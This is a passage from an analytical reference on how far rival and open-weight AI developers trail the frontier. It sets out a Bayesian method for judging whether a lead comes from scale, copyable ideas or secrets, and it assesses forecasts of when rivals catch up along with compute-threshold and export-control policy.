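Fable 5 also allows a comparison between skills within a single model, because its safeguards let rivals collect its coding answers but not most of its cyber answers. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in coding and well behind in cyber skills, as one would expect if access to outputs mattered. But Lambert had predicted in February that open models would stay close in coding because there is a lot of public code and it is easy to check whether a program works. Open models had also trailed by longer on realistic cyber attacks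 before Fable 5 existed. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists other American inputs that could differ between the two skills, including smuggled chips and practice tasks bought from American suppliers.

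## Combining the evidence into an estimate of novelty

A single lag doesn't show whether a rival was held back by a secret technique or a chip shortage. But rivals lack different things, so comparing which ones caught up, and in what order, can rule out explanations that a single lag can't. For example, OpenAI had plenty of chips but no general access to Claude Mythos Preview's outputs, while Moonshot had neither.

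The procedure below is this reference's own proposal, and nobody has tested it on a large set of cases. It has five steps:

1. Before any lag exists, write down how likely each explanation is
2. Track compute-rich and compute-poor rivals separately, and compare the order in which they catch up with the patterns in the table below
3. Update the probabilities for each match, and for each month without one
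4. Update them again for other evidence, such as how much compute the matching model used
5. Repeat the calculation with different starting probabilities, and report the range

### Who catches up first

A compute-rich rival is fast if it matches the capability within about three months, the time a new training run takes, and slow if it still hasn't after six. The limits are longer for a compute-poor rival, because even a threefold compute gap would delay a developer like DeepSeek by 5.3 months. For such a rival, less than about five months is fast and more than nine, the top of the ordinary range, is slow. Lags between these limits are weak evidence either way.

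| Compute-rich rivals | Compute-poor rivals | Likely explanation | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Slow | Scale | The method works only in large training runs; the leader withholds its outputs; the rival removes the capability before release |
| Slow | Slow | Secret know-how | Rivals aren't trying; a rival has matched in private; the leader spent far more on one model than anyone else |
| Fast or slow | Fast | A copyable idea, or distillation | The test flatters the rival; the compute gap is smaller than outsiders think; the rival had already started |

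The exception for large training runs matters because some of the field's best ideas help most at that scale. Epoch AI estimates the training gain from the Transformer at 10x to 50x at large scale, while multi-query attention, a smaller design change, gives no training gain. If two big developers had a method like the Transformer and the small ones had too little compute to benefit from it, the pattern would look as if scale alone had caused it.

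When a rival with little compute quickly matches a frontier capability, it may have copied the idea or learned from the original model's outputs. Replications can help distinguish the two. Lewis Tunstall, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, couldn't be completely sure that DeepSeek's R1 had not learned from OpenAI's outputs, but he told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*) that other laboratories' replication attempts suggest the recipe is good enough without them. That makes a copyable idea the better explanation for R1, though it doesn't prove that DeepSeek never used OpenAI's outputs.

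### Turning the pattern into probabilities

An analyst can combine such clues using Bayes' rule. The analyst starts with a probability for each explanation (the prior), multiplies it by the chance of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, and gets the posteriors by rescaling the results to add up to 1.

The explanations in this calculation must not overlap, so each one refers to the main source of the lead. "Scale" means more compute, "copyable idea" means something new that rivals can work out soon after the announcement, and "secret know-how" means something new that they can't work out that quickly.

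Suppose no compute-rich rival has matched a capability after six months. All the priors and chances in this example are invented.

| Explanation | Prior | Chance of no match after six months | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| Copyable idea | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Secret know-how | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.52 |

The products add up to 0.27, and dividing each by 0.27 gives the posterior probabilities. Secret know-how goes from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but its probability is still only slightly above 50%.

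The probability that the leader had something new of either kind rises much less, from 0.5 to 0.63, because a copyable idea also counts as new, and six months without a match makes that kind of idea less likely. The lag is therefore much better evidence about secrecy than about originality.

The invented probabilities imply that compute-rich rivals should fail to match 27% of jumps within six months. As a rough check, such rivals failed to match two of the four jumps in the historical record, GPT-3 and GPT-4, in that time. The 27% may therefore be too low, but four famous cases are not enough to establish that.

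The same six months without a match are much weaker evidence if the rival is short of compute. Suppose the chance of no match is 0.6 under scale, 0.3 under a copyable idea and 0.6 under secret know-how. With the same priors, the overall chance of no match is about one half, which fits the usual open-weight lag of six months. The posteriors are 0.59 for scale, 0.18 for a copyable idea and 0.24 for secret know-how. The delay counts against a copyable idea, but it can't separate scale from secret know-how, because both are equally likely to hold such a rival back.

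### Using an interval that is still open

The example already uses a censored interval. The analyst needs to estimate how likely it was, under each explanation, that the match would take longer than the time elapsed so far, but doesn't need to know when the match will come.

To update at other dates, the analyst needs chances for those dates too. The simplest assumption is a constant monthly chance of a match. The six-month figures for compute-rich rivals imply about 24% a month under scale, 32% under a copyable idea and 6% under secret know-how. With the original priors, this gives:

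| What compute-rich rivals have done | Scale | Copyable idea | Secret know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| No match after 3 months | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| No match after 6 months | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| No match after 12 months | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| Match within the first 3 months | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.06 |
| Match in months 4 to 6 | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |

A constant chance of catching up is unrealistic in the first weeks, because a rival that starts from nothing can't have finished training by then. The lack of a matching capability in those weeks is therefore weaker evidence of novelty than the table implies.

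An analyst who updates at three months and again at six should base the second update only on the chance of getting from month three to month six without a match. Applying the full six-month chances to the three-month posteriors would count the first three months twice and put the probability of secret know-how at 0.68 instead of 0.52.

A fast match nearly rules out secret know-how but hardly separates scale from a copyable idea. Matches by rivals with little compute can separate those two. After a match within three months, the posteriors are 0.54 for scale, 0.40 for a copyable idea and 0.06 for secret know-how. If a compute-poor rival also matches within six months, which has a probability of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4 under the three explanations, the posteriors become 0.41, 0.54 and 0.05. This assumes that the two matches are independent given the explanation, which is false if the smaller developer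 trained on the larger one's outputs.

### How much the priors matter

After six months, the answer depends heavily on where the analyst started:

| Priors (scale, idea, secret) | Secret know-how after 6 months without a match | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.92 |

At six months, an analyst who initially favoured scale as the explanation still considers it more likely than secret know-how, so a single figure reported then mostly reflects the analyst's prior. By twelve months, all four priors lead to the conclusion that secret know-how is more likely.

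Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounts for 80–90% of frontier performance, which is a reason to start with a fairly high prior probability that a lead comes from scale. The 80–90% figure is not itself that probability, because it is a share of a test score rather than the share of leads that come from scale. Two developers could each owe 85% of their scores to compute and differ only in the rest. Kaplan's account of Anthropic's models is a reason not to set the prior too high.

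### Observations that add more than the lag

Five other observations can move the estimate further than a few extra months of waiting.

- How much compute the matching model used. A match with a tenth of the leader's compute is hard to explain if scale was the source of the lead. Ordinary progress at MIRI's rates of 16x to 60x a year would cut the requirement by only about 2.7x to 4.3x in the 4.3 months between o1-preview and R1, so a tenfold saving was remarkable. After a full year, it would not be.
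- Whether the match holds on unseen tasks. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems that its maintainers update often, R1 solved 65.9% and o1 63.4%, DeepLearning.AI reports in *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. That suggests R1 had not simply memorised old questions. But the figures come from DeepSeek's own tests, and R1 beat o1 on only five of 11 benchmarks.
- How many rivals matched independently. DeepSeek and Alibaba announced reasoning models one week apart in November 2024, too close together for either to have built its model from scratch in response to the other. The wave of projects after R1 is much weaker evidence about OpenAI's secrets. Tunstall told Fortune (2025) that he hoped they would collectively "decipher the secrets of R1", and they had DeepSeek's published recipe to start from.
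- Whether small models soon follow. In DeepSeek's tests, a distilled model with 32 billion parameters beat OpenAI's o1-mini on every benchmark. A small model that good means the skill doesn't need a huge model to run. It does not mean that anyone could have found the skill without a large one, since R1 was the teacher.
- Whether the leader published its method. If rivals have the full recipe and still can't match the result, secrecy is no longer a good explanation, and the likely obstacles are compute, skill or interest. The clock for secrecy should therefore stop on the day of publication, even if nobody has caught up.

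These clues overlap. A small model that matches the leader will usually also have used little compute, so multiplying in both as if they were independent would exaggerate the case against scale.

### Evidence from the first weeks

Before any lag exists, the analyst still has the leader's own products and whatever researchers had published beforehand.

Price is a rough guide to a model's size, so Claude Mythos Preview's fivefold price increase made scale a more likely explanation for its capabilities from the first day. But a model five times as large needn't have used five times the training compute.

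The leader's next model can be more informative. If Anthropic had found a better general method, its other models should soon have jumped as well. Claude Opus 4.7, released shortly after Mythos Preview, scored only about one point above the older trend on Anthropic's internal index, which is within the margin of error. That favours an explanation specific to Mythos, such as its size, although Anthropic might not have had time to apply a new method to Opus 4.7.

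A developer may also publish its pretraining loss, which Kaplan says can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. A large jump in capability without a fall in loss suggests that the gain came from post-training. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) explains that each company measures loss with its own code, so an analyst can compare losses between one developer's models but not between developers. This evidence has so far come too late for early estimates. The figures showing that o1 had the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o appeared two years after o1.

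Earlier publications were available before anyone had matched o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues point out that by mid-2024 every major laboratory was publishing research on test-time compute, or ways to improve a model's answers by letting it work longer. OpenAI had published a paper on rewarding each step of a model's reasoning, and had hired Noam Brown, a researcher known for game-playing programs that search ahead before they move. In September 2024, an analyst could therefore have assigned a high prior probability to o1-preview relying on an idea that others could copy.

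### What the procedure would have concluded about GPT-3

GPT-3 looked much more secret after a year than it really was. Three months after OpenAI published it in May 2020, no rival had announced a match, and after six months there was still none. Using the invented chances from above:

| Prior for secret know-how | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, as in the example | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
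| 0.05, because OpenAI had published its method | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.47 |

The lower prior is the better choice because OpenAI had described the model's design and the scaling laws behind it. That row also assumes priors of 0.6 for scale and 0.35 for a copyable idea, and it gives scale a probability of about 0.64 at both three and six months. This was broadly right, since Rethink Priorities later found that compute was the main obstacle for most developers.

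By twelve months, though, even the analyst with the lower prior would have rated secret know-how about as likely as scale. That would have been a mistake, because DeepMind had finished Gopher in December 2020 and kept it private. With the original priors, learning of a match in the seventh month would have cut the probability of secret know-how from 0.52 to about 0.20.

Google's delay had a different cause. The company had the money and the chips, but it took about 18 months to produce PaLM, a better model than GPT-3. Scaling up language models doesn't seem to have been a priority there.

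Engineering know-how also accounted for some of the lag. OpenAI had not released the software it used to train GPT-3, so other developers had to work out how to spread such a large model over thousands of chips. In April 2021, a team that included Nvidia researchers described how to do this, and free software for it was publicly available. From May 2021, nine other developers' models of GPT-3's kind appeared within about a year, before Meta's deliberate replication. An analyst could have inferred from this timing that the missing engineering knowledge had contributed to the lag, though cheaper compute and growing interest also helped other developers catch up.

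### What it would have concluded about o1

For o1-preview, suppose the analyst had used the earlier publications to set priors of 0.3 for scale, 0.6 for a copyable idea and 0.1 for secret know-how.

Three months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek had claimed to match it in competition mathematics, while Anthropic had not yet passed it on the ECI. DeepSeek's speed despite having little compute suggests a copyable idea or distillation. If compute-poor rivals are also assumed to have a constant monthly chance of catching up, the probability of a copyable idea is about 0.64. OpenAI had hidden o1's full reasoning from users, which made its answers less useful for distillation.

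By six months, Anthropic had passed o1-preview with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which raises the probability of a copyable idea to 0.75. DeepSeek had also published R1's weights and method, along with evidence that the match took little compute. According to Epoch AI, the final training run for the model underneath R1 took 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. Suppose the chance of a match with so little compute is 0.1 if the lead came from scale, 0.5 if it came from a copyable idea and 0.3 if it came from secret know-how. The probability of a copyable idea then rises to 0.92, and the compute figure changes the estimate more than the extra three months do.

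This conclusion was right about the basic method, which other developers later reproduced. At twelve months, the analyst would have needed to add that the full benefit was harder to copy, since open models had taken much longer to catch up on broad or unfamiliar tests.

Anyone choosing these numbers in 2026 already knows how both cases turned out, so the exercise is a poor test of foresight. It does show which errors the procedure would have produced with the information available at the time.

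### Where the estimate goes wrong

The biggest weakness of the calculation is that it assumes rivals are trying to catch up. Google was not trying hard to match GPT-3, and a similar lack of effort may explain Anthropic's 5.4-month lag behind o1-preview. Cloutier and colleagues write that Anthropic never competed for the top of the leaderboards in the reasoning era because it was turning Claude into a coding agent.

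One remedy is to add "rivals aren't trying" as a fourth explanation. In the original example, suppose the analyst gives it a prior of 0.2 and scales down the other three priors in proportion. If rivals that aren't trying have a 0.9 chance of not matching the capability within six months, the probability of secret know-how falls from 0.52 to 0.28, and "rivals aren't trying" becomes the most likely explanation at 0.45. Rivals' job advertisements, papers and product plans can help the analyst choose that prior.

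A narrow benchmark can also make a competitor seem to have caught up when it hasn't. In May 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the leading American models on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presented the two events together as a sign of how fast a lead can shrink. But those benchmarks didn't test dangerous cyber skills, where government testers found Kimi K3 well behind, so its general scores were compatible with Amodei's estimate.

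The o1 estimate has the same weakness, because it depends on which test the analyst chose. If the analyst had required a match on the broad composite instead of competition mathematics, DeepSeek would still have been behind at six months. Without the compute evidence, the probabilities would then have been 0.49 for scale and 0.42 for a copyable idea, instead of 0.21 and 0.75.

Counting one event several times can also distort the estimate. If a second compute-rich rival has failed to match the capability after six months, treating that as independent evidence raises the probability of secret know-how from 0.52 to 0.81. That increase is far too large if both rivals were waiting for the same delayed chips. Similarly, a dozen benchmark thresholds that one model crosses on one day are closer to one case than to twelve.

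A lead in the market can also look like a lead in capability. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on their agent benchmarks, yet Anthropic had the advantage with users. They attribute that advantage to the whole product, including the software that gives the model its tools and manages long tasks. They report that Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion after the general release of Claude Code in May 2025.

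Rivals might need a year to win over Anthropic's customers even if they already had an equally capable model. Counting that year as catch-up time would make Anthropic's training methods look far more secret than they were. To avoid this, an analyst can run both models with the same simple software. If the performance gap disappears, Anthropic's advantage was in the product. If it remains, Anthropic's model is probably better, unless the shared software happens to suit it more.

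## Forecasting the next match, and how such forecasts have done

A forecast needs a date and a range. An analyst can get both from a survival curve, which gives the share of capabilities that rivals still haven't matched t months after the leader reached them. A simple one is

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/m)³)

Here m is the median lag, the number of months after which half of all capabilities are still unmatched. If the median is six months, about two thirds of matches come between three and nine months, the usual range for open-weight rivals, and one in nine takes more than a year. The shape of this distribution is a guess chosen for convenience, because there are too few past lags to test it. It has a long tail to allow for the slowest cases, which records of completed matches leave out.

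### A worked example

Suppose a leader announces a capability on 1 January 2027, and an analyst wants to know when an open-weight model will match it. The analyst starts with the earlier probabilities of 0.5 for scale, 0.3 for a copyable idea and 0.2 for secret know-how. For a rival short of compute, the invented chances of no match after six months were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. A curve with a median of 7 months roughly reproduces the 0.6, and one with a median of 4.5 months the 0.3. Weighting the two curves by the probabilities gives

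S(t) = 0.7 / (1 + (t/7)³) + 0.3 / (1 + (t/4.5)³)

To update the forecast, the analyst divides the curve by its value today. If 52% of capabilities are still unmatched after six months and 26% after nine, a capability that has gone unmatched for six months has about an even chance of remaining so at nine. This division also gives more weight to explanations that predict a slower match, so the analyst shouldn't update the probabilities of those explanations separately for the same months.

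| Months without a match | Share still unmatched | Chance of a match in the next three months | Median date | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 12% | Early July 2027 | Late March 2027 to early February 2028 |
| 3 | 88% | 41% | Late July 2027 | Late April 2027 to early March 2028 |
| 6 | 52% | 50% | Around 1 October 2027 | Mid-July 2027 to late May 2028 |
| 9 | 26% | 49% | Early January 2028 | Mid-October 2027 to mid-October 2028 |

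The first three months without a match hardly change the forecast, because few matches come that early. After six months, the forecast date moves later about as fast as time passes. The median remaining wait is three months after six months without a match, and still three months after nine.

The novelty estimate has little effect here. Whatever probabilities the analyst chooses, the median must lie between 4.5 and 7 months, a small difference compared with a range of almost a year. The estimate matters more for well-funded closed rivals, for which the chances used earlier imply a median of about 2.9 months for a copyable idea and 8 months for secret know-how.

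### When the leader is far ahead of trend

Claude Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance, so a base rate drawn from ordinary ones doesn't describe it well. Epoch AI found it about seven months ahead of trend on a version of the ECI built from cyber benchmarks. Open-weight models have recently been six to seven months behind in cyber skills. If they stay that far behind the trend line, they should reach Mythos Preview's level 13 to 14 months after its announcement, in May or June 2027.

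The same correction is smaller for general capability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's own capability chart that capability rose from about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 to about 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of that size had previously taken about six months. This one took two, so Mythos Preview was about four months ahead of trend. Adding Epoch AI's average open-weight lag of four months gives a forecast of early December 2026 for an open-weight match.

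That forecast was about six weeks too late, if Kimi K3.1 Pro counts as a match from its announcement on 23 October. One possible reason is that the correction assumes open developers stay on the old trend. If whatever sped up Anthropic also sped them up, they will catch up sooner. The two scores were also read off a chart by eye, so a six-week error is not surprising.

### The line that reached zero

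In June 2026, *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) forecast that open-weight models would catch up with closed ones around 3 December 2026. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, plotted the gap between them on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and extended a line of best fit to zero. Dborin accompanied the forecast with a joke that readers should cash in their pensions and move to a remote island.

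He didn't trust the line, though, and repeated the analysis on all 18 benchmarks available from Artificial Analysis. The average gap had barely changed, staying just under five months. Much of the improvement had come from coding, where the gap fell from 15 months to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks it had grown moderately. The same data could therefore support a forecast of parity by Christmas or a forecast of no change.

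On 3 December Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, scored 337 on the Progress Index, while Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, did come out that week, but it was even further behind.

Dborin's line was for a different index, the Intelligence Index, on which the gap had briefly looked much smaller. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that in October only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro, by three points. But the weights were not yet public, and by 4 December EconoTimes put Kimi K3.1 Pro 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. So the line failed on this index too, although someone checking in late October might have thought it was about to come true.

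Adding one new model also changed its date substantially. On the same index, yaroslavvb measured gaps of 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, 2.2 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June. A line from the first point to the second reaches zero in September 2026, while a line from the first to the third reaches zero around the end of March 2027, more than six months later.

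A deeper problem with extending a trend in the lag itself is that a backward-looking lag can reach zero only if an open model takes the overall lead. Followers need to copy faster to cut the lag from ten months to three, but their progress in copying is poor evidence that they are about to take the lead, as closing the last three months would require.

The direction of the trend depended on which measure was used. In the same month as Dborin's post, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that the gap on the ECI had widened slightly since October 2025. Anyone who looks through 18 benchmarks and extrapolates from the one where the gap is shrinking fastest will tend to pick a skill that open developers have worked on especially hard, or a run of luck that won't last.

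### Predictions of an equal to Mythos Preview

In June 2026, other forecasters predicted when the first open-weight or Chinese model would match Mythos Preview. Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, expected it in four to eight months. Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, expected it in the first quarter of 2027. Others predicted November or December 2026.

The scores depend on what "equal" means. For general capability, the best candidate for a match is Kimi K3.1 Pro, based on the indirect Progress Index comparison described earlier. For cyber skills, there may be no match yet.

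| Forecast made in June 2026 | General capability: announced 23 October, weights out 4 November | Cyber skills, as of 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| Mollick: four to eight months, or about October 2026 to February 2027 | Correct | Not yet settled |
| Others: November or December 2026 | Correct for the weights; the announcement came nine days too soon | Open until 31 December |
| Musk: first quarter of 2027 | The match came about two months before the period began | Not yet due |

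If Mollick's forecast of four to eight months ran from Mythos Preview's announcement instead of from June, the period would be 7 August to 7 December. The forecast would still be correct for general capability, but it would have only two days left for cyber skills.

The forecasts in the cyber column are hard to settle because partial matches keep appearing. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it completed the 32-step corporate attack in one of ten attempts. If one completion counts as a match, the match came on 16 July, sooner than any of these forecasters expected. But Kimi K3 averaged only 17 steps, whereas Mythos Preview had averaged 22 in its first test and the best American models had since reached 28.5. In 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

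By October the strongest open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index was Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Epoch AI found that the model could take security fixes for six Firefox releases, already published but not yet delivered to users, and turn them into working one-click attacks for about $1,000 each. A network defender may consider that close enough to "Mythos-level", even though GLM-5.3 scored well behind the best closed models on the index. A forecast about cyber skills can't be judged right or wrong unless it names a test and a score.

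A forecaster who mistook a backward-looking lag for a forward-looking one would have done worse on general capability than any of these three. In mid-June, the latest backward-looking lag was 3.4 months, for GLM-5.2. Adding that to the date of Mythos Preview's announcement gives 19 July. Kimi K3 came out three days earlier and fell short on both the ECI and the cyber tests, and no model matched Mythos Preview on general capability for another three months.

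The forecasts that did well gave ranges that were months wide and stayed near the usual open-weight lag. Their success isn't very impressive, since a four-month range around an ordinary lag should be right fairly often. Such a range is still a better forecast than the exact date from the trend line.

### Does any of this beat "the same as last time"?

The plainest forecast is that the next lag will be about as long as the last one. For 3 December 2026, this rule would have done better than either of Dborin's June figures:

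| Rule applied in June 2026 | Forecast gap | Error against Raschka's 93 days |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the trend line | 0 months | 3.1 months too short |
| Average of 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Almost 2 months too long |
| Same as GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | 0.3 months too long |

The rule's accuracy was partly luck. The three forecasts come from different tests than the outcome, and on 4 November, when the gap was only 64 days, the same rule would have given a forecast 1.3 months too long.

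The rule also did reasonably well for Mythos Preview. In the last completed match on record at that point, GLM-5.2 caught up with GPT-5.2 after six months. Adding six months to 7 April gives 7 October, about two weeks before Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and four weeks before it published the weights.

Raschka's figures allow a slightly fairer test, because they all use one index. The major Chinese and American open-weight releases that he lists before Ergo were 71, 130, 95 and 64 days behind. That leaves two lags that all the simple rules can try to predict:

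| Rule | Kimi K3, actually 95 days | Kimi K3.1 Pro, actually 64 days | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as last time | 130 days | 95 days | 33 days |
| Average of all earlier lags | 101 days | 99 days | 20 days |
| Continue the last change | 189 days | 60 days | 49 days |

Continuing the last change gave both the best forecast and the worst, roughly as expected from a rule that follows noise. Averaging did best overall, but only because of one good guess. Other sources suggest errors of similar size for the "same as last time" rule. CAISI's estimate went from eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro to six for GLM-5.2, so the rule would have missed by two months. Epoch AI's average went from three months to four, so it would have missed by one.

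There is no evidence yet that a forecast based on a novelty estimate does better, because nobody has made such forecasts in advance. For open-weight rivals, any improvement would be small, since the novelty estimate can move the median by at most 2.5 months. The plain rule, or an average of several recent lags on the same test, is the better default for the central date. The survival curve is still useful for putting a range around that date and updating it as months pass.

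The novelty estimate can help more when conditions change, because both the plain rule and the average assume that followers will keep their current advantages. tilmanr and Schaeffer argue that the current Chinese lag doesn't show what the gap would be if American developers slowed down. A slowdown or tighter security would change how much followers could borrow. An analyst who knows why rivals are behind can at least work out which way the lag should move, which can't be inferred from the last lag alone.

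Finding out which approach is better will take a long time. Suppose a novelty-based forecast is half a month more accurate than the plain rule on average, and the difference between their errors typically varies by about 1.5 months from case to case. An analyst would then need about 70 independent matches for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. yaroslavvb found only 23 open-weight releases that set a new record between 2023 and June 2026. At that rate the test would take about ten years, and it would actually take longer because several of those releases came from the same few companies and were not independent.

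## Using the estimate in decisions about compute

A government that wants to preserve a lead in AI can restrict chips, help developers protect their know-how, or control who gets to use the best models. Each policy suits a different explanation of why rivals are behind or how they keep up. If leads come from scale, export controls on chips should lengthen them, and a threshold for training compute should pick out the most capable models. If leads come from secrets, protection against spies and leaks matters more. If rivals keep up through distillation, controlling who can collect the leading models' answers matters most.

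### Why one lag fits several policies

Suppose an open-weight rival is the usual six months behind, and each year its compute doubles and its efficiency grows sixfold. In the lag formula, quite different combinations of compute gap, secrets and copying produce this lag. The table shows how three of these combinations would respond to a change.

| Explanation of the six-month lag | New lag if copying stops | New lag if the rival learns every secret | New lag if the compute gap doubles |
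|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute gap, no secrets, 2.9x gain from copying | 11.1 months | 6 months | 9.3 months |
| Threefold compute gap, secrets worth 1.15x, no copying | 6 months | 5.3 months | 9.3 months |
| Tenfold compute gap, secrets worth 5x, 14.4x gain from copying | 18.9 months | None | 9.3 months |

Stopping all copying would add 13 months to the lag in the last case, five in the first and nothing in the second. An official who knows only that the lag is six months can't tell which of these to expect. (The "none" is too pessimistic, because a rival that already knew the leader's methods would gain less from copying its answers.)

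The last column is the same in every row, so chip controls can lengthen a lag even if scale isn't the main reason for it. The exception is a capability that depends on one idea the rival hasn't had. Taking away some of the rival's chips may make little difference until it has that idea.

Security also matters under every explanation, because a rival that steals a model's weights gets the capability immediately. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it by stealing weights, copying secrets or distilling models. Parrack, citing RAND, adds that the leading developers are not on track to secure themselves against a state. The case for guarding methods depends more on how valuable the secrets are than the case for guarding weights does. Even perfect security wouldn't stop a rival from discovering a method independently.

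### How cheaper training spreads a capability and preserves a lead

Any policy based on compute has to allow for the falling cost of training. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, reports that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Such savings let more developers afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. They also let each developer, including the leader, get better performance from the same budget, which it calls the performance effect.

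A leader might reach a capability with 10²⁶ FLOP when a follower can use only 10²⁵ and a university group only 10²³. If their compute budgets stay fixed and efficiency grows sixfold a year for all of them, the follower reaches the capability after about 15 months and the university group after nearly four years. But by the time the follower catches up to that capability, the leader's effective compute has also grown tenfold, so the follower still has only a tenth of the leader's effective compute.

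Pilz, Heim and Brown conclude that large investors in compute will usually be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities. Overseeing a few big developers can therefore address the worst risks for a time, but everyone else has to prepare for those capabilities to spread.

The leader's advantage lasts only while there is room to improve. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute helps little with that task and followers can catch up. Leaders can also lose the advantage by publishing a model's weights. But leaders have been raising their spending faster than smaller developers and publishing less about their methods, both of which widen the gap.

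### What compute thresholds assume

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also use 10²⁶ FLOP to define a frontier model.

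Such a threshold is useful because a developer can estimate a model's training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. Its weakness is that the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Pilz, Heim and Brown. If efficiency has grown three- to sixfold a year since its release in March 2023, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with 60 to 800 times less compute. A regulator who wanted to cover every model at GPT-4's level would have to lower the threshold to between about 10²² and 10²³ FLOP, which would bring in many small developers.

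A threshold could still identify the newest and most capable models, as long as their training runs keep growing. Kaplan's statement that most Claude models of 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP casts doubt on that growth. Those models fall outside California's definition, even though some of them advanced the frontier. A developer that kept every run below 10²⁶ FLOP would not count as a frontier developer, however large its revenue.

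Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but open-weight developers' models would be close to it. DeepSeek V4 Pro's pretraining used slightly less compute than the European threshold, although post-training may have taken it over. Kimi K3 would cross the threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, which lets it deal with a capable model that used little compute.

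Specialised models are harder to identify using compute thresholds. Pilz, Heim and Brown note that an early version of AlphaFold needed only 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a thousandth of GPT-3's training compute. Biden's executive order had a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and AlphaFold would have been far below that too.

If know-how explains most leads, a limit on final training runs targets the wrong activity, because developers find better methods by running experiments. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, prefers a cap on all the compute companies use for AI research. This cap would cover experiments and would apply even if no single model were large. But an auditor would have to separate research from serving customers, which often happen on the same chips.

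### Have export controls lengthened the lag?

The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls the controls "incredibly successful". It cites executives at leading Chinese developers who say a shortage of compute is one of their main constraints. It also cites an analysis which found that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. China also lacks the most advanced chipmaking machines and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need.

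Yet Chinese models have stayed within months of the frontier. Anthropic attributes this to talent, distillation and evasion of the controls. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to US government and media reports, DeepSeek trained what was then its latest model on banned chips. The Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their main models on restricted chips in South-East Asian data centres. The controls allow this because they cover the sale of chips, not remote access to them. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close this gap, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

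If evasion tripled a Chinese developer's compute, its lag would be about 5.3 months shorter at the growth rates used above, enough to hide most of the effect of a chip shortage. But the possibility of evasion also makes the argument for the controls hard to refute, because supporters can take a long lag as evidence that the controls worked and a short one as evidence that China got around them. Critics can conclude from the same short lag that the controls are unenforceable.

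The controls may also have been slow to take effect. Chips that a company bought before a ban keep working for years, and Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules. DeepSeek used H800s to train R1's base model, so R1's short lag is weak evidence about the effect of the stricter rules that followed.

A delayed effect should lengthen the lag over time. If training compute kept growing at the rates Epoch AI found up to January 2025, 2.9x a year for leading Chinese models and 4.8x elsewhere, the lag would grow by about two months a year. If leaders' compute grew fivefold each year while followers' doubled, the lag would grow by more than four months a year.

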